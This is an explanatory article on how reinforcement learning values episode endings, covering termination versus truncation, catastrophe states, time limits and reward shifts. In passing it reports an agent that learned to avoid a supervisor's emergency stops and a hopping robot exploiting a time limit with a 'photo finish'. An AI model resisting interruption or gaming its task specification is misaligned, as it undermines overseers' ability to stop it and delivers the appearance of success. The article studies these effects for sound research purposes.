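# How the end of an episode is valued in reinforcement learning: termination, truncation and absorbing catastrophe states

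## What an agent learns from the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts on an environment, which may be a board game, a simulated robot or a real robot arm. Training usually proceeds in episodes. An episode runs from a starting state until something outside the agent returns the environment to a starting state. This return is called a reset. It undoes whatever the agent did, so a fallen robot is upright again and chess pieces are back on their starting squares.

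An agent trained in this way reaches the end of an episode thousands or millions of times, and each time the learning rule must assign a value, usually zero, to what comes after. This value matters most for actions that cause irreparable damage. The agent gets no further experience of the damage once the episode ends, so the assumed value largely determines how bad the action appears.

### Reward, return and value

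At each time step, the agent observes a state s, such as the position of every piece on a board or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. It takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards from a given step on:

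return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward is multiplied by γ once for each step it lies in the future, so with γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite even when the rewards never stop. A reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

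The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. An agent with accurate Q-values takes the action with the highest one. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because the Q-value already accounts for everything that might follow from the action, however remote.

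### The critic and its target

Nobody hands the agent these values, so it has to estimate them. The learned function that does so is the critic: a table with one entry per state in small problems, a neural network in large ones. One way to train a critic is to wait for the episode to finish and add up the rewards. Many algorithms use a shortcut instead. The return from this step equals the reward at this step plus γ times the return from the next step, so a single step already supplies a target for the estimate of V(s):

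r + γV(s′)

Training moves the critic's estimate for s a little way towards this target. The target includes V(s′), the critic's own estimate for the next state, and using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. The effect of a distant reward spreads backwards through the critic's estimates, from each state to the one before it.

At the end of a task there is no next step to estimate. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation of the widely used environment library Gymnasium, gives the target in a form that covers both situations:

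r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

The variable "terminated" is 1 if the step ended the task and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − terminated) is a mask that equals 1 on an ordinary step and leaves the target unchanged. When the step ends the task, the mask equals 0 and removes the second term, whatever the critic would have estimated for s′, so the target is just the reward r and everything after the ending is valued at zero.

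Unlike the critic's other values, the zero for a terminal state is stipulated. Training corrects a wrong estimate for an ordinary state using the steps that follow it. No steps follow a terminal state, so training never tests the zero.

### Termination as a state that pays nothing for ever

Termination is an ending that is part of the task itself. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes it as a signal that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task. The paper also explains how termination is usually represented in theory, where episodes need not end. The agent enters an absorbing state that no action lets it leave, and the reward there is 0.

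Ending an episode is equivalent to moving the agent into an absorbing state where every reward is zero. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 has return 1 + γ + γ² if it then terminates, and the same return if it continues into the absorbing state, because all later rewards are 0. The critic's targets also agree. If an absorbing state gives a constant reward c at each step, its value must satisfy V = c + γV, so V = c/(1 − γ). *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) writes the value after termination in this form. When c = 0, the value is 0 and the target is r + γ × 0 = r, which is the masked target. A designer who replaces this zero value with another number V is in effect giving the agent a reward of (1 − γ)V at every step for ever.

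Winning a game and destroying a robot therefore both lead to a state worth 0 under this rule, and they differ only in the reward on the final step. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on what the agent would otherwise have earned. If every further step would bring a negative reward, ending is better than continuing.

### Endings imposed from outside

Truncation ends an episode for a reason outside the task, at a point where reward would otherwise have continued. The most common cause is a time limit, which the programmer sets so that training includes many different starts. The Farama Foundation gives another example, in which a robot steps outside the area available to it and the experiment has to stop, although the boundary isn't part of the task it is learning. The environment needs a reset after a truncation, as it does after a termination, but the agent's last state still had a future,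 so the target should keep its second term. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) named this partial-episode bootstrapping. The critic bootstraps from the last state of the truncated episode as if the episode had gone on.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent may cross the line at a speed and angle that would put the car into the wall a moment later, because a crash after the finish doesn't affect the return. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent drives as though the race continued, so it loses some time over the measured laps but approaches the line in a state from which it could keep driving. The two versions can have the same simulator, reward and stopping point, and differ only in one flag in the training data.

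Data collection can also stop before an episode ends. Many training programs gather experience in windows of a fixed number of steps, update the critic, and then continue from where they stopped. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that computes such updates on graphics processors, treats the edge of a window as a separate case, in which the episode is still in progress but the next state is outside the stored data.

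Damage to the world is distinct from both termination and truncation, and it need not end the episode. One of the test environments in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) is a maze with trenches. An agent that falls into a trench can move around inside it but cannot get out without a reset, and resets come only after 500 steps. The fall sets no flag, so the critic's target is still r + γV(s′) at that step and at every step in the trench. The critic learns how bad the fall is from the many unrewarded steps that follow. If programmers use a single "the episode is over" signal both when the task ends and when data collection stops partway through it, the critic will get the wrong target in one of those cases, and damage that leaves the episode running triggers no signal at all.

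### Catastrophe states and irrecoverable states

A catastrophe state is an absorbing state that stands for an unacceptable and permanent outcome. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call any irreparable error a catastrophe. Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) have the engineer list the unsafe states, such as a walking robot lying on the ground. Each unsafe state leads back to itself and gives a reward of −C at every step, whatever the agent does, so its value is −C/(1 − γ). Plain termination is the special case in which C is 0.

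A catastrophe usually becomes unavoidable before it happens. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, already so close and so fast that braking immediately will not prevent a collision. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction using the terms viable and unviable. Its example is a car on a slope that is safe for now but certain to crash because its engine is too weak to climb back up.

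Engineers can normally say which states are catastrophes, but they can seldom list the irrecoverable ones, which requires detailed knowledge of how the system moves. Thomas and colleagues do not require such a list, because the agent can learn the low value of these states through bootstrapping. A low value at a crash lowers the estimate for the state one step earlier, then for the one before that, back to the last point where braking would still have helped. If the value at the crash is too high, bootstrapping will also make the estimates for all the states that lead there too high.

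### A machine worth 100

For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that a machine runs. The agent can run the machine or wreck it. Wrecking it gives a single reward of 10, say for the scrap, and nothing afterwards. The discount factor is 0.99.

With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the machine running is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The one-step target gives the same value, 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Wrecking the machine gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, so no future value is added and the target is 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. An agent that maximizes discounted return will not wreck the machine, because doing so loses 90.

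The training data contain no entry of −90, though. The step on which the agent wrecks the machine is recorded with a reward of +10, the largest single reward in this environment. The loss consists of rewards the agent never receives, so the agent can detect it only as a gap between two of the critic's estimates, and the critic must first learn the estimate of 100. If the critic starts with every value at zero and learns the value of simply running the machine, with each update moving the estimate all the way to its target, the estimates go 1, 1.99, 2.97 and so on. They pass 10 only at the eleventh update, and until then wrecking the machine looks better than running it.

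The discount factor matters just as much. At γ = 0.9, a working machine is worth exactly 10, the same as wrecking it. Below 0.9, wrecking the machine at once is worth more than running it for ever, even though the rule correctly treats the wreck as permanent. An agent that counts only the next few steps will also go wrong, so a time limit can cause the same mistake.

An agent can learn to avoid ending an episode solely because it would lose future reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor who could trigger an emergency stop. They took an agent that already had a policy and trained it further with the reward for a stop set to zero, which should have left the policy unchanged. But they marked each stop as a termination, and the agent learned to avoid stops while its success rate at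 landing collapsed. They attribute this to the agent losing all the other terms in its objective when an episode ends, a loss that outweighs everything else. They then recorded stops as truncations, which keeps γV(s′) in the target, so any penalty must come from the reward. The demonstration covers only one simple environment, but it isolates the effect of termination, since nothing else could have discouraged the stops.

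### What the reset hides

The mask sets the value after the wreck to zero, as if the machine were gone for good, but the environment then resets and the next episode starts with a whole machine. The agent goes back to earning 1 per step and never acts in the aftermath, however many machines it wrecks. Since no later reward reflects the damage, more training of the same kind can't correct the zero. The value would stay at zero even if wrecking the machine also set fire to the workshop, which would make the true value of the aftermath far lower.

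Without the mask, the return continues across the reset, so the next episode's rewards count towards this one's return. Wrecking the machine once and then running its replacement is now worth 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 109, compared with 100 for leaving it alone. Because each wrecked machine is replaced without penalty, the best policy is to wreck every machine on its first step, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000.

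In a middle case, the wrecked machine stands idle until a reset happens to occur. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, model resets as part of the environment, with a small probability ε at each step that the next state is a fresh starting state. They put common practice at one reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. At the frequent end of that range, ε = 0.01, and again with no mask, a wrecked machine is worth about 50 because a new one will probably arrive fairly soon. Wrecking is then worth about 60, so the apparent loss from it drops from 90 to 40. With one reset every 100,000 steps, a rate that Sharma and colleagues think reasonable for a robot working largely on its own, wrecking is worth 10.1 and the apparent loss is nearly 90 again. They argue that the episodic setting hides the burden of providing resets, and that algorithms developed in it can perform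 poorly once the resets are removed.

A reset can also make two outcomes look identical when one of them is permanent. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld, a small map of squares, with two goal squares. The agent could leave one goal, but the other was absorbing, and only a manual reset could free the agent from it. Reaching either goal completed the task, so the policy trained on the task reward favored neither. The reward did not account for the time a person would spend moving a real robot out of the absorbing state.

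Resets also make it easier to find out what an action does. Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward for ever, another leads to low reward for ever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. With resets, the agent can try both and know the answer after two episodes, but without them it gets only one try, and no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. They write that nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, and periodic resets are one form of that assumption. Instead of assuming this, they give the agent a mentor it can ask what to do in an unfamiliar state. They prove that, under standard assumptions and provided that similar states call for similar actions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it has to ask both shrink towards zero.

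## Time limits mistaken for endings

Programmers put time limits on episodes for two reasons. Some tasks end at a fixed time. A football match, for example, lasts 90 minutes, and a goal after the final whistle doesn't count. Other tasks, such as walking, have no natural end, and the programmer stops each episode after perhaps 1,000 steps so that the agent practises from many starting states.

Pardo and colleagues concluded that an agent with a real deadline must be able to observe how much time is left, whereas if the limit only serves training, the critic must bootstrap at the limit. Control theorists had long known the first point, but Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning research and its popular benchmarks largely overlooked it. The usual code treated the limit as the end of the task and didn't let the agent observe the remaining time, which is wrong for both kinds of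 limit.

### Tasks with a real deadline

When the return counts only the rewards up to a deadline at step T, a state's value depends on how much time is left. A robot with 500 steps left can collect far more reward than one in the same posture with five steps left, but the critic receives identical inputs for both unless the observation includes a clock. The critic's target is r on the last step and r + γV(s′) on every other step. Training pulls its estimate towards an average of these targets, which is wrong at almost every step of the episode. Adding the remaining time to the observation, which Pardo and colleagues call time-awareness, lets the critic learn a separate value for each combination of state and time left.

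"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" gives the Last Moment problem as its simplest example. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every step there gives a reward of −1. Jumping on the last step earns 1, because the episode ends before the first penalty. Ignoring discounting, jumping with n steps left afterward earns a total of 1 − n, so jumping any earlier earns at most 0. If the time limit is T steps, a time-aware agent can learn to stay in A for T − 1 steps and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time can't learn this for any T above 1, and the best it can do is stay in A.

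Jumping is the right choice if nothing after step T matters, but a very bad one if the world goes on. With γ = 0.99, being in B forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the jump is worth 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98. The deadline removes all these penalties from the return.

A deadline can also make a risky action worthwhile. In the Queue of Cars problem, a driver is in a slow line of traffic, nine slots from an exit that gives a reward of 1. Waiting in the queue is safe and advances the car with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, a driver who always waits eventually reaches the exit, while one who always overtakes has a 1 in 9 chance of colliding before advancing each slot. With one slot and one step left, waiting reaches the exit with probability 0.5 and overtaking with probability 0.8.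 A collision then loses only reward that the deadline would have cut off.

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. The time-aware agent learned to take more or less risk depending on its position and the time left. Agents that could not observe the time left learned worse strategies, which varied with the random seed.

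Pardo and colleagues then compared PPO with and without the clock on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. The clock significantly improved performance and stability. With γ at 0.99, the agent without a clock often kept pace at first and then levelled off. They explain that in some of the tasks, as the agent gets better at staying upright, more of its episodes reach the limit, so more of its targets conflict. With no discounting, the agent without a clock often failed altogether.

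One of these tasks is Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Trained with a 300-step limit and a clock showing the time left, the robot hops normally until time is nearly up, then throws itself forward to gain a little more distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The robot would fall if the simulation continued, but the episode ends before the fall can affect the return. The policy solves the task as given, but it would be useless for a robot that has to keep going.

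The machine from the previous section gives the same result. It earns 1 per step while it runs, and wrecking it pays 10 once. Suppose a time limit counts as termination. With k steps left, running the machine to the end is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(k−1) = 100(1 − 0.99^k)

This comes to 10.47 with 11 steps left and 9.56 with ten. So with ten or fewer steps left, wrecking the machine is worth more than keeping it. An agent that can observe the time remaining does even better by waiting, since each step of delay earns 1 and reduces the discounted value of the 10 by only about 0.1. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the best policy is to keep the machine for 999 steps and wreck it on the last. If the limit counts as truncation and the critic's estimates are accurate, keeping the machine is worth 100 at every step, including the last, so wrecking it is never the better choice.

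### Limits that serve only the training

When the task has no deadline, the agent doesn't need a clock, and the mistake lies in the critic's target. Without a clock, the agent can't save the wreck for the last step, but a short limit can lead it to do something worse. Suppose that training episodes last T steps and the machine runs throughout. One step in T is the last, with a target of 1, and all the others have a target of 1 + 0.99V. The critic settles on the average:

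V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V

The limit therefore acts as a second discount. With 1,000-step episodes, the running machine appears to be worth 91 instead of 100, and with 100-step episodes, about 50. With 11-step episodes, the combined discount factor is exactly 0.9 and the machine appears to be worth 10, as much as wrecking it. With shorter episodes, the agent prefers to wreck the machine immediately, at any point in the episode.

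Pardo and colleagues worked out a similar distortion in their Two-Goal gridworld. One goal pays 50 and the other, in the opposite corner, pays 20. Each move costs 1, and staying put costs nothing. Episodes start in a random cell and stop after three steps or on reaching a goal. They trained three agents with Q-learning, which here stored a Q-value for each action in each cell, and gave the time-aware agent a separate table for each time step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agents learned these policies:

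- The time-aware agent goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time, and otherwise stays put.
- The ordinary agent, which has no clock and treats the limit as an ending, always heads for the nearest goal, even when it cannot arrive in time.
- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping heads for the goal that pays 50.

The first policy is best if the three-step limit is real, and the third is best if it isn't. The ordinary agent's policy is best in neither case. Its values show why. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. From cells further away, one step in three happens to be the last of the episode, so the value of the next cell enters the target only two times in three:

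v = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × v′

At one, two, three and four steps from the larger goal, the ordinary agent's values are 49, 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0. With bootstrapping at the limit, they are 49, 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6. Suppose an agent is four steps from the larger goal and one step from the smaller one, which is worth 19 from there. The ordinary agent takes the smaller goal because 19 is more than 12.0, while the bootstrapping agent heads for the larger one because 44.6 is more than 19. The ordinary agent's 12.0 is also too high for a real three-step deadline, because a goal four steps away is out of reach. The estimate includes some reward from beyond the deadline, but too little to give the right policy for unlimited time.

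Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent without a clock on short episodes (the paper gives 200 steps in one place and 300 in another) and bootstrapped from the last state whenever the limit stopped an episode. In test episodes of up to a million steps, about two hours, the agent hopped for the whole time, although in training it had never gone more than a few seconds without a reset. It significantly outperformed ordinary PPO, including a version trained on the default 1,000-step episodes. The robot that threw itself over the finish line had the same body and a similar training limit, but rewards after the limit did not count in its training.

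"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" reports a large gain from bootstrapping at the time limit on a task with no terminal states, in which a ball has to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. Every training episode ends in truncation, so an agent that treats the limit as termination learns from a wrong value target at the end of each one.

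The mistake also harms learning from stored data. Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the critic trains repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large buffer can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, a gridworld with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. When they treated the limit as an ending, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew. Bootstrapping at the limit made learning much faster, and buffer size then made almost no difference.

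This can happen because each step has a reward of −1. If the time limit counts as an ending, the last step of a timed-out episode has a target of −1, wherever the agent is. That is also the correct value for the final move into the goal, so a cell where the agent ran out of time looks as good as a cell next to the goal. An untrained agent often runs out of time. Once it improves, it stops producing such records, but with a large buffer the critic keeps training on the old ones.

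### Damage the critic has never learned about

When an episode stops at a time limit, bootstrapping replaces the incorrect future value of zero with the critic's estimate for the last state, so the learning target is only as accurate as that estimate. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent that always starts from the same place may not be able to explore enough within a short limit to make the estimate reliable. They recommend randomizing the starting states.

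The danger is greatest when the last state is a damaged one. Suppose that wrecking the machine no longer ends the episode, and the wreck earns nothing until the time limit. On the last step, with correct bootstrapping, running the machine is still worth 100, while wrecking it is worth 10 + 0.99V(wreck), which is 10 if the critic has learned that a wreck is worth 0.

But suppose that every wreck in the training data happened on the last step. The environment reset after each one, so no step in the data starts from a wrecked machine, and the critic has never had a target for that state. A neural network still outputs a value for it, and if a wrecked machine looks much like a working one, that value may be close to 100. Wrecking the machine on the last step then looks worth 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 109, against 100 for keeping it. The agent appears to gain 9 by wrecking the machine when it actually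 loses 90, because the bootstrapped value leaves out the damage.

In many environments this error would correct itself. The agent would try wrecking the machine earlier in the episode, and the idle steps that followed would lower the estimate. The error lasts if the damage can occur only at the end, for example because the agent needs the whole episode to reach it.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines methods in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. These methods first fit a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, then have the agent practise inside the model, starting from recorded states. Each practice run is cut off after a few steps because prediction errors accumulate. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a run, whatever the policy. These "edge-of-reach"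 states appear in the data only as the next state s′, never as the state s from which a step begins. The critic's estimates for them enter its targets, but training never updates those estimates. Sims and colleagues call this "bootstrapping from the void".

Their evidence comes from replacing the learned model with the true simulator. Although this removed all prediction errors, scores collapsed in most of the tasks. The score of a leading method, MOBILE, fell from 87.7 to 7.2 on one data set from a two-legged walking robot, and from 112.6 to 6.1 on one of the Hopper data sets. MOBILE and similar methods subtract a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. Sims and colleagues argue that this penalty had been keeping agents away from edge-of-reach states by accident, because the model tends to be uncertain in the same places. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappeared.

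Sims and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a small environment where the agent moves a point around a plane. Practice runs lasted ten steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, and then the policy began to aim for places the critic had no data about. After about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states, the critic's values grew without bound, and the final policy ignored the reward. When they inserted the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, a change to only 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

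The machine example can produce the same runaway growth. Suppose the network always gives a wrecked machine the same value as a working one. Once the working machine's estimate reaches 109, the target for wrecking it becomes 10 + 0.99 × 109 = 117.9, which raises the estimate again. The growth stops only at 1,000, the value of wrecking when a free replacement followed every wreck.

The missing data are steps that begin with the machine already wrecked. A programmer can obtain them by starting some episodes in that state or by letting some episodes run past the usual limit. A few of these steps may not be enough. An idle step has a reward of 0 and a target of 0.99V(wreck), so the first full update lowers the estimate only from 100 to 99. After ten updates, the apparent value of wrecking the machine has dropped to 99.5, just below the 100 for keeping it. Getting the estimate for the wreck below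 1 takes 459 updates. Marking the wreck as a termination sets its value to zero at once, but the programmer has to know that wrecks are possible and be able to detect them.

Where such data are unavailable, the critic can at least be trained to give cautious estimates. Sims and colleagues train several critics on the same data and use the lowest estimate in the target. The critics' estimates tend to differ for states missing from the data, so the lowest one is low there. With the true simulator, this method scored 101.2 on the walking data where MOBILE had scored 7.2. It lowers estimates according to how unfamiliar a state is, whether or not anything is broken.

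### From "done" to "terminated" and "truncated"

For years, the standard software made it easy to get the target wrong. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned four things after every step: an observation, a reward, a flag named "done" and a collection of extra information. The flag was true whenever the environment needed a reset, for whatever reason. The extra information did record whether a time limit was responsible, but the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, found that many programs never looked at it. They computed the critic's target like this:

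```
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - done) * vf_next_state
```

On July 21, 2022, the Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a common algorithm for learning Q-values). Only one of them, from Google's TensorFlow Agents, handled time limits correctly. TensorFlow Agents had its own interface, in which each step returns a discount factor instead of "done". The discount factor is 0 at a termination, which removes future rewards from the target, but it isn't 0 at a time limit.

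Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The corrected line is the masked target from the previous section:

```
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - terminated) * vf_next_state
```

The developers considered gentler changes, such as a "done" flag containing the extra information, or a returned discount factor like Google's. They rejected both partly because old programs would have kept running with the mistake and shown no error message. They also objected that a discount factor belongs to the learning method, while Gym is meant to describe only the environment. Returning five values instead of four makes old code fail immediately. Even so, a programmer can restore the original bug by defining "done" as "terminated or truncated" and leaving the old target line in place, because that line then stops bootstrapping at time limits,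 where the environment only needs a reset.

Both flags can be true on the same step, for instance if a robot falls over just as its time runs out. The sample code in the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* checks for termination first and, if the episode has terminated, sets the future value to zero. The corrected line has the same effect because it doesn't use "truncated". Checking for termination first is correct because the robot has fallen whether or not its time has run out.

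Whoever writes the environment has to decide whether a time limit is part of the task, because the terminated and truncated flags don't determine that. If it is, the Farama Foundation counts reaching the limit as termination and requires the observation to include the remaining time, and Gym supplies a wrapper for this. Whoever writes the environment also has to decide whether a collision, or a cap on a language-model agent's tokens or turns, is part of the task.

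A program can use the right flag and still evaluate the wrong state. Many training programs reset the environment automatically as soon as an episode ends, so the observation returned with the last step is the first observation of the next episode. *Design Decisions*, the documentation of gxm, a library for reinforcement learning environments, warns that bootstrapping from this observation corrupts the value estimate.

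In the machine example, the critic would be evaluating the replacement machine, so wrecking the old one on the last step would again have a target of 109. This time, more data would not help, because the target never uses the critic's estimate for a wreck, which may already be accurate. gxm solves this by returning two observations, one from after the reset and one from the state in which the episode stopped. The two differ only on truncated steps, and returning both takes extra memory.

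### Truncation in locomotion and robot training

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the effect of bootstrapping at the time limit on simulated walking and running. They used TD3, an algorithm that trains its critic from a replay buffer, and repeated each experiment ten times. The standard limit was 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping at the limit significantly improved results, especially for the four-legged "Ant" and the two-legged "HalfCheetah". These two reach the limit more readily than the other robots, and HalfCheetah episodes can end only there. This fits the explanation that wrong targets at the limit cause the damage, since a robot that usually falls before the limit produces few of them. Reda and colleagues remark that papers often leave this detail undocumented.

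*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, includes an option for episodes abandoned at the time limit. It sets the target for the last state to the critic's current estimate, so that the state has no effect on training. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot simulation in which the critic can predict a fall from the robot's posture but can't predict a time-out, because the observations contain no clock. The paper's solution is to add the expected future reward to the reward on the timed-out step. The researchers also looked at several existing programs and concluded that many avoid the problem by assuming that environments never time out, or do so only on the last step of a batch.

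Adding the estimated future reward when the data is collected works for PPO, which discards each batch of data after using it. It works less well for algorithms that reuse old data from a replay buffer. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) adapted one such algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), to train legged robots in 8,192 simulations at once. They explain that a future value computed at collection becomes outdated because the critic and the policy keep changing while the step is in the buffer. They therefore store the observation from just before the reset and recompute its value each time they train on that step.

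Their mask is b + 1 − d, where d is 1 for any ending and b is 1 for a time-out. It equals 1 on an ordinary step or after a time-out, and 0 after a failure. If a robot fell on the step when time ran out and the simulator set both flags, the mask would be 1 and the critic would bootstrap from the fallen robot's state, whereas Gymnasium's rule would give 0. With this and several other changes, SAC matched PPO on the robots they tested. They did not test the time-out correction separately, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it.

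In PPO and related algorithms, an ending affects the calculation in two places. These algorithms estimate an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. A common method works backwards through the stored steps:

advantage now = r + γV(s′) − V(s) + γλ × advantage at the next step

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight later surprises get. After a termination, both V(s′) and the next step's advantage must be dropped. After a truncation, V(s′) must be kept, but the next advantage must still be dropped because the next stored step belongs to a different episode. *rl-triton* uses "terminated" to mask the value and the combined flag to mask the next advantage. The value stored at the next position also comes from the new episode, so the calling program must supply the value of the true last state.

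Mistakes here are hard to notice because they usually produce plausible numbers instead of a crash, so the library's developer checks each calculation against a slow, independent version. PufferLib, a fast competing library, still had a single "dones" flag in the version the developer tested, with no way to supply a value for a truncated episode.

Another approach is to let the episode run on until the missing reward is too small to matter. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, train a critic before the main training begins, using the summed rewards from complete runs of a policy that imitates an expert. Stopping these runs at the usual limit T would make the sums too small. They extend the limit to

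T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max)/ln γ

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and τ is the error they are willing to accept. For the machine, with a maximum reward of 1 and an accepted error of 1, this means 459 extra steps. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, the extended limit reduced the number of environment steps needed by 10.4%. The method has a further advantage where damage is concerned. If the machine is wrecked on step T, the extra steps contain the idle time that follows, so the sum includes the true cost and doesn't depend on what the critic makes of an unfamiliar wreck.

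An evaluator who has only recorded data can't run the policy for extra steps. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) evaluates robot-arm policies from recordings that end either in success or in a time-out. A robot that timed out may have failed for good or may have been about to succeed. If the evaluator assumes it would never have succeeded, a policy that recovers from its mistakes looks worse than it is.

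The method first assigns values to the states in successful recordings, according to how many steps remained before success. When a state in a timed-out recording resembles one of these, the method gives it the successful state's better value and passes that value back to the states before it. In a cloth-folding task, where the robot's operator was not skilled at handling cloth and often had to recover from setbacks, the method recognized states on the way to success more than twice as well as the next-best method.

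It was consistently the worst, though by a modest margin, at recognizing that a timed-out episode had failed. Some failures looked so much like successes that they were given the same values. The method also helped less when the robot had to place a square nut on a peg. The policy had never learned to pick up a dropped nut, so it could not recover from a drop, and before the drop the failed attempts often looked identical to the successful ones.

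## Agents that seek or avoid death according to the sign of their rewards

An agent receives zero reward after termination, which is worse than a future of positive rewards and better than a future of negative ones. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, so designers can choose the constant for convenience. If episodes can end, the constant can determine whether an agent avoids death or seeks it.

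### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step. In a task without end, this changes the return of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. The same is true if all episodes have one fixed length. But if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, an episode of n steps gains

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

which depends on n. A positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a simple example, a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. If the reward becomes +1 per step, the best policy avoids the goal.

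In the machine example, running the machine earns 1 per step and is worth 100, while wrecking it gives a reward of 10 once and ends the episode. Adding c to each reward until the episode ends makes running worth 100 + 100c and wrecking worth 10 + c. Subtracting 0.91 is enough to make wrecking the better choice, even though running still earns 0.09 per step. If the shift also applied to the steps after the wreck, wrecking would be worth 10 + 100c and running would stay ahead by 90. The choice reverses only because rewards after the episode ends stay at zero while all the others shift.

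Designers often charge the agent for each step so that it works quickly. Suppose each step costs 1, the goal is 50 steps away and γ is 0.99. Carrying on is worth

−(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ −39.5

If a fatal accident carries a penalty of 20 and ends the episode, dying at once gives a return 19.5 higher than finishing the task. The penalty would have to exceed 39.5 to deter the agent here. With 22 steps or fewer to go, the agent loses less than 20 by carrying on, so it finishes the task. An untrained agent that takes long detours therefore has more to gain from dying than a skilled one.

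A programmer can also change the terminal state's value from its usual zero. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends lowering this value when rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids the ending, and raising it when they are negative, so that the agent gets there quickly. This works if every ending is of one kind, but not if the task has both a goal and a fatal accident. Raising the value of both endings makes the accident even more attractive, because the agent can reach it sooner than the goal.

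### Missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved how the sign of the rewards affects AIXI, Hutter's earlier idealized agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It updates these weights with experience and picks the actions with the highest expected return under them. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to prove results about an agent that can learn any computable environment.

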